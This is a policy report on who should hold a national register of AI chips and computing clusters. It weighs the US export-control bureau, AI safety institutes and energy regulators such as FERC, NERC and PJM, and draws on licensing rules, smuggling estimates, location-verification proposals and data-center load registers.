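# Which government body should hold a national register of AI chips and computing clusters: an export-control agency, an AI safety institute or an energy regulator

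## What a national compute registry records and what its holder must do

A national compute registry is an official record of who owns and who operates the advanced AI chips in a country, how many chips there are and where they are. Three kinds of existing public body could plausibly keep it. Export-control agencies hold licensing data on chips, AI safety institutes understand the systems that run on them, and energy regulators can see how much power data centers draw.

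As of December 2026, no country appears to have a full registry. The U.S. Congress is considering legislation that would permit a partial one. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a bill from Senator Tom Cotton, would allow the Secretary of Commerce to keep a record of advanced chips with the location and current end user of each. Representative Bill Huizenga offered a House version in June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It grants the same power but does not direct the Secretary to apply its requirements to chips inside the United States. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on December 3 that Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a slate of chip bills. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, added a day later that Scott's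 was the last approval needed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill, which Congress had not yet passed. Under the June wording, the record would be optional and would mainly cover exported chips, not those in American data centers.

### Chips, clusters and a specimen record

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built for training or running large AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) limits the term to high-end data-center chips intended for AI work, which excludes gaming cards and laptops. Lawmakers need a more precise definition and tend to take one from export law. The Senate bill covers integrated circuits under classification numbers such as 3A090 on the US control list, along with computers under related numbers.

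A cluster is a set of AI chips, usually in one building, networked closely enough to work on one task. The minimum size for registration is a policy choice that largely determines how many people must register. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would cover clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, a common unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. Nvidia's standard server holds eight H100s, so a cluster of three servers would be covered. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing, partly to protect privacy.

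One entry in a registry might look like this. The companies, address and serial numbers are invented.

| Field | Specimen entry | Use of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Chip model | Nvidia H100 | Fixes the speed of each chip and the export rules that apply |
| Quantity | 4,096 | Gives total capacity when multiplied by the speed |
| Serial range | HX-2040001 to HX-2044096 | Lets a visitor match a chip in a rack to the entry |
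| Owner | Alder Leasing LLC | Identifies who may sell the chips |
| Operator | Brightwater Cloud Inc. | Identifies who runs the machines and controls access |
| Site | Hall 3, 200 Canal Road, Dayton, Ohio | Shows where to go to count them |
| Date of transfer | March 14, 2026, from Corvid Servers Inc. | Links the entry to the previous owner's |

Owner and operator are separate fields because finance companies often own chips that a cloud company runs. The registry does not list the cloud company's customers. The serial range is not fully reliable, since a label can come off. Sastry and colleagues suggest adding a physical identifier during production, possibly a "physically unclonable function", which identifies a device by its tiny physical irregularities. They say that how to do this cheaply without harming the chip is still an open question.

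The site is probably the hardest field to fill without the operator's help. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI, using public sources, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company but identified the facilities that house only 15% of them. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, so a wider search would find more. Still, satellite surveillance is reliable only for facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. At that ratio the specimen cluster would draw about 4 megawatts, so a government would do better to require its operator to declare it than to search for it.

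### Why governments might want one

Export enforcement has the most political support of any purpose for a registry. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who described how a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. The chip could be diverted at each sale. Tavenner cites one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. If a chip turned up in the wrong place, a registry would give investigators its last declared holder, and that company would have to explain itself. Smugglers could still lie about the chips they hold.

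A second use is the oversight of large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models. A cluster can perform at most *N × r × t* operations, where *N* is the number of chips, *r* the peak speed of each and *t* the running time. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. Running at peak speed for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the specimen cluster could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a third of the 10²⁶ that Sastry and colleagues give as an example of a training threshold. A regulator could rule out a run above the threshold in that period without looking at any code, provided the chip count was correct and the operator had no other chips to add. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) builds on the same arithmetic by having a data center account for enough of its chip-hours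 that the remainder would be too small for a violation.

The third purpose is still hypothetical. If governments agreed to limit AI development, each would have to declare its chips to the others. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing capacity to come under control through declarations when a country joins, with detection reserved for what stays hidden. The 2025 draft treaty likewise has domestic authorities locate chips and adds international verification. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an international agency to monitor national regimes, and would bar states without a certified regime from importing advanced chips. Under that rule, a country would need reliable records before it could import those chips.

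The registry idea predates all of these plans. Sastry and colleagues set it out in February 2024, drawing on suggestions from 2023. They described an international ledger to which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, and which auditors would use to detect diversion and assign liability. They called it an option to explore and asked how a corrupt or oppressive government might misuse it. Later authors have mostly been less tentative. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) extends reporting to the factories, which would log production volumes and specifications. Seven of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a chip location registry. Their comparison covers technical feasibility but not legal or commercial obstacles, so the count is evidence that designers agree on a registry but doesn't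 show whether governments are ready for one.

### The nuclear precedent

The nearest working model is the state system of accounting and control, through which a country accounts for its nuclear material and reports to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Most countries have signed comprehensive safeguards agreements with the IAEA that require them to maintain such a system. The state first reports all the material the agreement covers, then reports each change in the inventory and, after every physical stocktaking, a balance. IAEA inspectors take their own measurements to check those figures. The national authority keeps the country's records, a job that two agencies share in the United States.

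The central calculation adds receipts to the opening stock, subtracts shipments and losses, and compares the result with a physical count. If Brightwater starts the year with 4,096 chips in the specimen cluster, receives 512 and scraps 128, the books should show 4,480. If a count finds 4,470, ten chips need an explanation. Chips are easier to account for than uranium because they can be counted exactly, whereas accountants of nuclear material must allow for measurement error in powders and liquids.

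The comparison with nuclear material is weak in other respects. Sastry and colleagues point out that chips are not radioactive, so customs officers have a harder time detecting them at a border. Chips are also identical copies of a design, and a competitor can release a different design of equal power, so the list of registrable models goes out of date. They are bought and sold commercially, both new and second-hand. The most serious difference is that most AI development takes place on rented chips that customers reach over a network, so a regulator with an accurate count of the chips in a building still doesn't know who is using them or for what. Someone can also move a finished model elsewhere as a file, and running it takes far less computing power than training it did. A regulator can therefore follow the nuclear precedent in keeping the register, but it is a poor guide to what can be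 inferred from the records.

### The five tasks of a registry holder

The registry holder is the public body legally responsible for the record. Its first task is to collect reports, including an opening declaration of existing chips and notices of later transfers. It must decide who files them (seller, owner, operator or all of them), on what form and by what date. Entries go out of date as chips fail or move. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that registrants confirm or update each entry twice a year. The paper describes a register of AI models, but the same rule can apply to chips.

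The holder must then check what it has received, mostly through reconciliation, which means comparing independent records of the same chips and explaining any difference. If Corvid reports selling 4,096 chips and Brightwater reports receiving 4,000, the holder must find out why. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that inspectors compare entries with factory output, customs and shipping documents, and the purchase records of large cloud companies.

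The holder must also correct the register, which is a separate job from checking it. It needs the authority to amend an entry, a way for the registrant to object, and a history of earlier versions so that nobody can change an entry unnoticed. Most discrepancies will probably be clerical, but a company that expects a penalty for every mistake it admits has a reason not to report them.

The holder's fourth task is to decide what to disclose and what to withhold. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator with a full picture of frontier computing would be a "uniquely attractive target" for commercial and state espionage, and that even one employee moving to a competing firm could do damage. They advise narrow requests for information, secure channels and limited access. A holder might publish national totals, let named agencies see individual entries, and give foreign partners only what an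 agreement requires.

Finally, the holder must be able to assemble a file on a suspected offense and send it to a body that can impose fines, since it may have no power to do so itself. McKernon and colleagues favor fines set as a percentage of annual turnover, and would also require third parties to check that a model is registered before they use it. Rules for a chip registry could similarly forbid the sale of unregistered chips.

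### What the holder is not

The register's holder must keep records precise enough that an inspector who visits a site and counts the chips could prove them wrong. It may employ inspectors or borrow them. McKernon and colleagues describe how the US Federal Select Agent Program, which oversees dangerous pathogens and toxins, both maintains a national database of the organizations that handle them and confirms the entries by inspection.

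A registry holder would have to know how many chips have arrived, but a licensing authority records how many it has approved, and the two numbers can differ widely. In November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released US licensing records for Nvidia and AMD chips bound for China. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) put the requests at 3.4 million chips and the approvals at more than 879,000. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) noted that the entries were marked "Approved, not shipped", and Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) found it unclear how many had arrived.

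Like a registry holder, a statistical office collects data from individual companies, but it does so to publish totals. It typically promises companies that it will not use their answers against them. This promise encourages candor, but it also prevents the office from performing the fifth task.

### The candidates and the tests

The export-control candidate in the United States is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of advanced chips. The range of sales it oversees is growing. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports a November rule that restricts sales to certain third-party data centers abroad and adds five countries to the license requirement.

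AI safety institutes test advanced models and develop methods for measuring their risks. The American institute, CAISSI, is also in the Commerce Department. It was first called the US AI Safety Institute, then CAISI. Congress has considered giving a related job to NIST, the department's standards agency, where the institute began. *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, by the law firm King & Spalding, describes a bill that would have NIST run a public registry of frontier models.

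Energy regulation involves several bodies. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate electricity transmission and oversees the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces grid reliability standards. The Energy Information Administration (EIA) compiles the government's energy statistics. U.S. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, would require data center operators to submit information on their electricity and water use.

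Five tests bear on the choice among them:

- Knowledge of chips: how much the body already learns, through its ordinary work, about chip models, quantities, owners and sites.
- Technical expertise: whether its staff can tell a plausible entry from an implausible one, for example whether 4,096 H100s could run on the power that a building draws.
- Enforcement reach: whether it can compel reports from everyone in the chain of sale, at home and abroad, and have false ones punished.
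- Independence: how free it is from political direction, from the companies it records, and from any other mission that would give it a reason to shade the figures.
- Ability to share: whether the law lets it pass entries to other agencies, to the legislature and to foreign partners, and whether those who supplied the data can trust it to pass on nothing more.

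## What export-control agencies know about chips

BIS learns about chips mainly through sales that need its permission. Sales to China currently require the most paperwork, so a shipment there shows the most that BIS's files can contain. Suppose Corvid Servers, the invented seller in the specimen entry, wants to send 1,000 Nvidia H200 chips to a cloud company in Shanghai.

### One shipment through the files

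Corvid must first classify the chip. BIS has controlled advanced chips since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the controls a year later, and the main measure of a chip has since been its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is its peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, and the bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. An H200 can perform about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or about 15,832. It runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. The main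 control entry for AI chips starts at a TPP of 4,800, well below the H200's. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000. Classification supplies the chip model for a registry entry and gives a regulator a common scale for adding up different chips.

Corvid next applies for a license. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse such a sale to China. BIS now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, which includes the H200 but not the B200. In return, Corvid must name the buyer and the end user, state the quantity and the chip's peak power consumption, and describe the recipient's physical security and its procedures for screening customers. It must also list any intended remote users who are in China or seven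 other places, including Russia and Iran, or whose parent company is based there.

These details fill the quantity, owner and operator fields, and perhaps the site field, although the address on an application could be a head office. The specimen entry has no field for the list of remote users. The quantity is only a planned figure, since a license is usually valid for four years and the seller doesn't have to use it. Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s.

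Before the chips leave, an independent American laboratory must confirm that they perform as the application described, and it may do so by testing a sample from the batch. Corvid then files an entry in the Automated Export System, the government's electronic record of exports, with the date, quantity, recipient and license number. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimates that filing takes three minutes. The entry adds the date of transfer and replaces the planned quantity with the quantity actually shipped.

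After delivery, BIS may send an officer to check whether the chips are where they should be. In the interview with Tavenner, Feldgoise listed these overseas end-use checks among BIS's sources of information on diversion, along with trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips and companies' own disclosures. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in selected shipments under investigation, according to *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), a Reuters story carried by Nation Thailand.

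| Step | Registry fields filled | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Chip model | Whether the chips match the description, until a laboratory tests a sample |
| License application | Planned quantity, owner, operator, sometimes site | Whether the sale will go ahead |
| Export filing | Quantity shipped, date of transfer | Where the chips go after they arrive |
| End-use check | Operator and site, confirmed on one day | Later moves, and all the shipments that nobody visits |

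None of these steps routinely produces a list of serial numbers. An officer who finds 1,000 H200s in Shanghai can therefore confirm the count but may not be able to tell whether they are the 1,000 that Corvid sent.

Most shipments leave fewer records. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but other companies manufacture them outside the United States, as Feldgoise notes. A server shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia never passes through an American port, so there is no export filing. (The January policy avoids this problem for China, because only exports from the United States qualify for case-by-case review.) Many sales also need no license. A British company can normally buy chips for use in Britain without one, unless its parent is Chinese. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced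 Computing Items* (2026) clarified in May that the requirement depends on where the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so sales to a Chinese company's London subsidiary would need a license.

### What the November 2026 rule adds

The newest rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on November 19, 2026. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the export restrictions, and credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

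According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is an aggregate TPP of 12 million. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes about 758 H200s, or 95 of Nvidia's standard eight-chip servers, to reach the threshold. It takes about 333 B200s. An operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading the work across several buildings, because data centers that share resources over a network count as one.

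A later change of use can also require a license. If a data center in Norway bought its chips for local customers and then rented 800 H200s to a Chinese company, it would need a license at that point, even if it had bought the chips second-hand. Data centers that already provided this much computing power to such companies have 90 days to obtain one.

These applications will give BIS some information about who uses the chips, but only for data centers with substantial Chinese business. A foreign operator with few Chinese customers does not have to apply. Neither does an American data center that rents chips to a Chinese company, since the rule applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries.

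The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. According to Johnson, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Exporters can sell to buyers with American headquarters or an American parent without a license, as long as they report the sale to BIS. This exemption would cover, for example, chips for an American cloud company's data center in Malaysia.

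That reporting duty is the closest BIS has come to running a registry, because it requires reports on transfers that don't need permission. So far it covers only five countries, and its terms could still change, as BIS is taking public comments until January 19, 2027. The same rule formally withdrew most of the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system and given BIS records on many more countries.

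### Finding chips after delivery

License applications and export filings list where chips are supposed to go. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers for its article *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the initial export. The Chip Security Act is an attempt to give BIS a reliable way to find out.

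The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Secretary of Commerce a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent to or transferred within foreign countries. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations, and location signals from the chip itself. Companies would also have to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still in a permitted place, or when there is evidence of tampering.

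Ping-based location verification measures how long a message takes to travel from the chip to a trusted server and back. Signals in optical fiber cover roughly 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than about 1,000 kilometers from the server. Several servers in different places can narrow the area down. The method can show that a chip is not in China, but it won't identify the building or hall, so a registry would still need a declared address.

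Feldgoise and two colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared five kinds of location check: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes pings. They wanted a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and concluded that only physical inspections and pings currently qualify. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. Feldgoise still told Tavenner that pings have serious limitations and that inspections are a useful supplement, especially for following up a lead.

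*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software-only ping system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, and argues that it would work better in combination with a central chip registry. That seems right, because a chip's location is much more informative when there is a declared location to compare it with. For example, a chip's presence in Malaysia would be suspicious if its last declared site was in Brazil.

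In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could implement them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. It has since moved in that direction, announcing on November 30 that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to adopt software that can track its processors for US government audits. If this works, Nvidia may have the best record of where exported chips are.

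Other critics find the bill too slow or too vague. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" audits would let an operator move incriminating equipment before inspectors arrive, and that the deadline for the first mechanisms has grown from 180 days to a year. Commerce might not require more advanced mechanisms until about four years after enactment. Rehman, who claims no legal experience, would also make the optional record of chip locations and end users mandatory. This change matters most for a registry, because the bill's duties to verify locations and report failures could produce alerts without anyone ever compiling a list of chips.

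The act's prospects depend on the annual defense bill, which was still awaiting a vote on December 4, 2026. Faisal reports that congressional leaders might release the package within days, that it includes two other chip bills, and that Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than 50 years. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) criticizes this route for inhibiting debate on the proposal. If the one-year deadline survives and the president signs the bill in December 2026, the first mechanisms would be due by December 2027.

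### Resale and smuggling

Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, which gives some idea of how much is missing from BIS's files. Two published figures are close to that estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates 466,000 chips, with a 90 percent range of 211,000 to about 1.1 million, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk estimates 452,000 H100-equivalents. These two figures are close partly because they use different units. In H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's estimate is about 660,000.

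Epoch AI used both supply-side and demand-side evidence to estimate how many chips had been diverted to China. For the supply side, it gathered indictments and press reports about chips diverted from legitimate channels, which totalled almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undiscovered schemes. It assumed that about a quarter of diversion had been discovered, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for a range of 10 to 80 percent.

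For the demand side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each one handles. Following earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, it assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each moving about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It added an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. Repeated random draws from all these ranges gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents on the supply side and 700,000 on the demand side. The published estimate blends the two.

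The two methods roughly agree, which gives some confidence in the order of magnitude, but the exact total depends heavily on a detection rate that no one has measured. Epoch AI had to work from court papers and journalism because no public record compares the chips delivered abroad with the chips still in place.

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, while Nvidia's own inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The 50,000 missing chips are an allegation, and Epoch AI said it was possible that none had gone to China. A registry holder would compare imports with inventories in the same way, but in this case a chip company and a news organization did it.

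Prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a company that was passing it on to China. According to the indictment, that company had no capacity to store or use most of the servers it bought. A real company named in the end-user field can still be a front, so a registry holder would want evidence that the named operator has a building with enough space and power.

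To address the resale gap, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) has proposed that BIS use its existing authorities to require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. A legitimate resale in Singapore would then leave a record even if it needed no license.

### The gap at home

BIS has the least information about the example cluster in Dayton, Ohio. It knows the H100's total processing performance because Nvidia has classified the model. But Corvid sold the 4,096 chips to Alder Leasing inside the United States, so the sale involved no license application or export filing, and overseas end-use checks do not cover domestic sites. BIS therefore has no record of how many chips were sold, their serial numbers, who owns and operates them, where they are or when they were transferred.

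The one exception is that a company applying to sell an H200-class chip to China must state how many units of that model it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States. BIS needs the figure because exports to China may not exceed half of the computing power shipped domestically. If Nvidia had supplied 500,000 H200s to American customers, it could send up to 250,000 to China. The total doesn't show who has the chips or where they are, but a registry holder could compare it with the number of H200s registered in the United States to see how many were missing.

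Chips that a company makes for its own use are harder to trace. Google and Amazon design AI chips and install many of them in their own data centers. Installing these chips in an American data center involves no export and possibly no sale. A registry that relied on sellers' reports would miss them, so it would also need declarations from data center operators.

### The case for BIS as registry holder

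In 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that would have made companies file quarterly reports on their most powerful AI models and computing clusters. The most direct proposal for a register came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) urged BIS to also create a registry of large concentrations of advanced chips in the United States, down to the individual processors. The proposed rule rested on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

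The institute wanted chip makers to report large purchases and the buyers' identities, data centers to report the models and numbers of chips they held, and large owners to report resales. BIS would then develop standards for checking the entries more directly, including through features on the chips that reveal their location. This design would close most of the domestic gap for large sites, and the data-center reports would cover chips that companies made for themselves.

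But it would have covered few sites. The institute adopted the executive order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at the rate used earlier for the specimen cluster. The institute noted that a cluster of that size could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 11 days, and suggested that 10¹⁹ might be more appropriate. Even that threshold equals about 10,000 H100s, more than twice the number in the specimen cluster.

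Convergence Analysis' *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, a report published on the Effective Altruism Forum before the 2024 election, argued that BIS could register nearly all the high-end AI chips on sale by working with two or three companies, because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market. Export law already offered models for registering manufacturers and tracing transfers. The report acknowledged that most other designers kept their chips and sold access to them over the cloud. The market-share figure therefore covers only chips that are sold, and overstates how much of the country's computing power the sellers could report.

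The report also identified two obstacles. To track transfers between foreign companies, the United States would have to extend its claim to regulate foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, and allies would probably object. The Bureau of Industry and Security was also "severely underfunded," and although a president could order it to set up a registry, only Congress could pay for one. A registry could strain the bureau considerably, because even a modest one would have to handle regular updates on millions of chips. By comparison, the bureau expected its January 2026 policy to bring in 100 more license applications a year.

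BIS's strongest apparent advantage is its licensing files. For a licensed shipment to China, they can cover every field of a register except the serial numbers, at least on paper. They are less complete for chips that go from an Asian factory to a country where no license applies, and they lack most of what a register would need about chips in the United States, which has more AI computing capacity than any other country. Nearly everything the Future of Life Institute proposed that BIS collect about domestic chips would have been new.

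BIS could build a register faster because it already has a legal definition of the chips that matter, a scale for comparing them, an electronic filing system, and established dealings with the few companies that sell most of them. If BIS has the legal power to demand monthly sales reports from Nvidia and AMD, it could use them to record the model, quantity, first buyer and date for most new chips sold in the United States. It would still have to ask someone else which building the chips were in and whether they were running.

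## What energy regulators can learn from power use

The company that sells electricity to a data center is more likely than BIS to know where the chips are and whether they are running. A few thousand H100s use as much power as a small town, and to get that much, an operator usually has to apply to a utility for a connection, give an address and accept a meter. Energy records are therefore most useful for the register's site field and for domestic clusters, but they contain very little about the equipment inside the building.

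### Four kinds of record

In the United States, four kinds of organization collect different information about data centers.

FERC works mostly by ruling on documents that utilities and grid operators file, and it does not keep a list of data centers. A data center appears in those filings when someone disputes who should pay for its power lines, or whether it may connect directly to a power plant. FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026), for example, concerns large electricity users beside power plants.

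NERC keeps a register of the companies that must follow its reliability standards, such as the owners of power plants and transmission lines. It is now preparing to add data centers.

Local utilities hold the most detailed records. In comments to FERC, the grid operator PJM (2025) noted that local distribution companies and transmission owners, not PJM, connect new electricity users. A utility's file on a data center would normally include the customer's name, the address, the capacity requested and, after connection, the meter readings. State utility commissions oversee the utilities and set retail rates. Grid operators such as PJM use the utilities' figures to forecast demand.

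EIA is planning a survey of data centers, which would give it information on individual sites, though it could publish only totals.

| Body | What it records about a data center | Main gap for a chip registry |
|---|---|---|
| FERC | Filings and disputes that involve the site | No list of sites |
| NERC (planned) | Owner and operator of the site, electrical models, operating data | Sites below 50 MW, and the chips in all of them |
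| Utilities, with state commissions and grid operators | Customer, address, requested capacity, metered use | What the customer does with the power |
| EIA (planned) | Annual energy use and physical characteristics of sites from 1 MW | Changes during the year |

### NERC's register of data centers

NERC is interested in data centers because of the risk they pose to the grid. Supply and demand must balance at every moment, so a sudden loss of demand can be as disruptive as the loss of a power plant. NERC has reviewed incidents in which data centers and cryptocurrency mines cut their power use at the same time in response to a voltage disturbance. On May 4, 2026, it issued its rarest level of alert about the behavior of data-center loads (Maksimov, *Information Is Power*, 2026).

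NERC had already promised new rules by the end of the year, but FERC wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable. FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026), issued on July 16, set a December 31 deadline for the first standards. FERC also told NERC to write criteria for registering data centers and said it expected them by the same date. A plan for further standards is due by March 1, 2027.

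The order quotes NERC's proposed definition of a computational load, which is the power demand of information technology equipment such as servers, storage and networking hardware. NERC also had to define a site before it could register anyone. *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026), a presentation by an employee of the Texas utility CenterPoint Energy, reproduces the August wording. It defines a computational load site as one or more buildings or installations at a single location that take power from the bulk grid and primarily contain equipment for software services, "artificial intelligence training, deployment, and delivery", cryptocurrency mining or other data-center computing.

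This may be the closest thing to an official American list of places where AI training happens. But companies that host email would qualify as well as companies that train AI models, and NERC would not have to record which of these a site is used for.

The August notice from NERC (2026) creates two types of registered company, the Computational Load Owner and the Computational Load Operator. They resemble the owner and operator fields of a chip registry, but they refer to the site, not the chips. If a property company owns and maintains the building in the specimen entry, NERC would register that company as the owner, and Alder Leasing, which owns only the chips, would not appear. Brightwater might not appear either if it rents one hall from a company that operates the whole site.

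On April 1, NERC proposed registering sites that had at least 20 MW of demand and took power at 60 kilovolts (kV) or more, if at least 1 MW of that demand was computational load. On August 19, after public comments, it raised the minimums to 50 MW and 100 kV and replaced the 1 MW test with the definition of a site. A site must meet both minimums, so a 60 MW data center that takes all its power from local lines below 100 kV would not have to register.

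Brinckman reports that NERC counted 41,827 MW of active data-center load and expected another 37,675 MW by the end of 2027, for a total of 79,502 MW. The new threshold of 50 MW and 100 kV would cover 86 percent of this total, and raising the minimum to 75 MW would reduce the share to 80 percent. The figures come from responses to NERC's alerts and a commercial dataset compiled by Aterio, so NERC already has a partial list of sites.

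Coverage of 86 percent is good for a reliability regulator, which cares most about the largest loads, but the missing 14 percent is a bigger problem for a chip registry. It amounts to about 11,300 MW. Most of that surely doesn't power AI chips, but a tenth of it could run more than 600,000 H100s.

The companies on the register would have to follow three new standards, one on the connection and electrical modeling of a site, one on operating data and communications, and one on protective equipment and the recording of disturbances. All three concern how the site behaves as an electrical load. A grid engineer needs to know how a site's power supplies and backup systems will respond to a fault, and can find out without asking how many processors they feed.

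The register does not exist yet. In mid-October, the standards still needed approval from NERC's board and from federal regulators (Walton 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Brinckman's August timetable put FERC's approval in the first quarter of 2027.

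### Texas and PJM

Texas already has a 75 MW threshold for large loads in force. Its utility commission approved the definition in May 2025 for the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, and a state law, Senate Bill 6, adopted the same figure a month later. Brinckman points out that the rule has no minimum voltage and does not distinguish computing from industry. A list based on it would include large factories, so someone would have to pick out the data centers.

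PJM's plan looked more like a registry from the start. PJM, the largest US grid operator, serves all or part of 13 states. On July 27, 2026, it announced a register of data centers and other large users whose power it might cut during a shortage (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). PJM forecasts that data centers will account for 30 of the 32 gigawatts of demand growth between 2024 and 2030, according to the American Public Power Association. It wanted utilities to add enough generating capacity to match their new large loads. In an emergency, areas that had not done so would have had to reduce demand first.

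On October 9 FERC rejected most of this plan, reasoning that the power cuts would intrude on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). It seems to have kept the register, however. According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from December 4, FERC has approved a requirement for utilities in PJM to report users of 50 MW or more to a large-load register. Breslin (2026), in *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*, gave a compatible account in October, describing a big change in how the grid tracks huge new users even though FERC had blocked the most controversial parts.

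PJM's register has an advantage over one that relies on declarations from data centers because the utility files the report. To stay off the list, a data center operator would have to mislead its own electricity supplier, which bills it every month.

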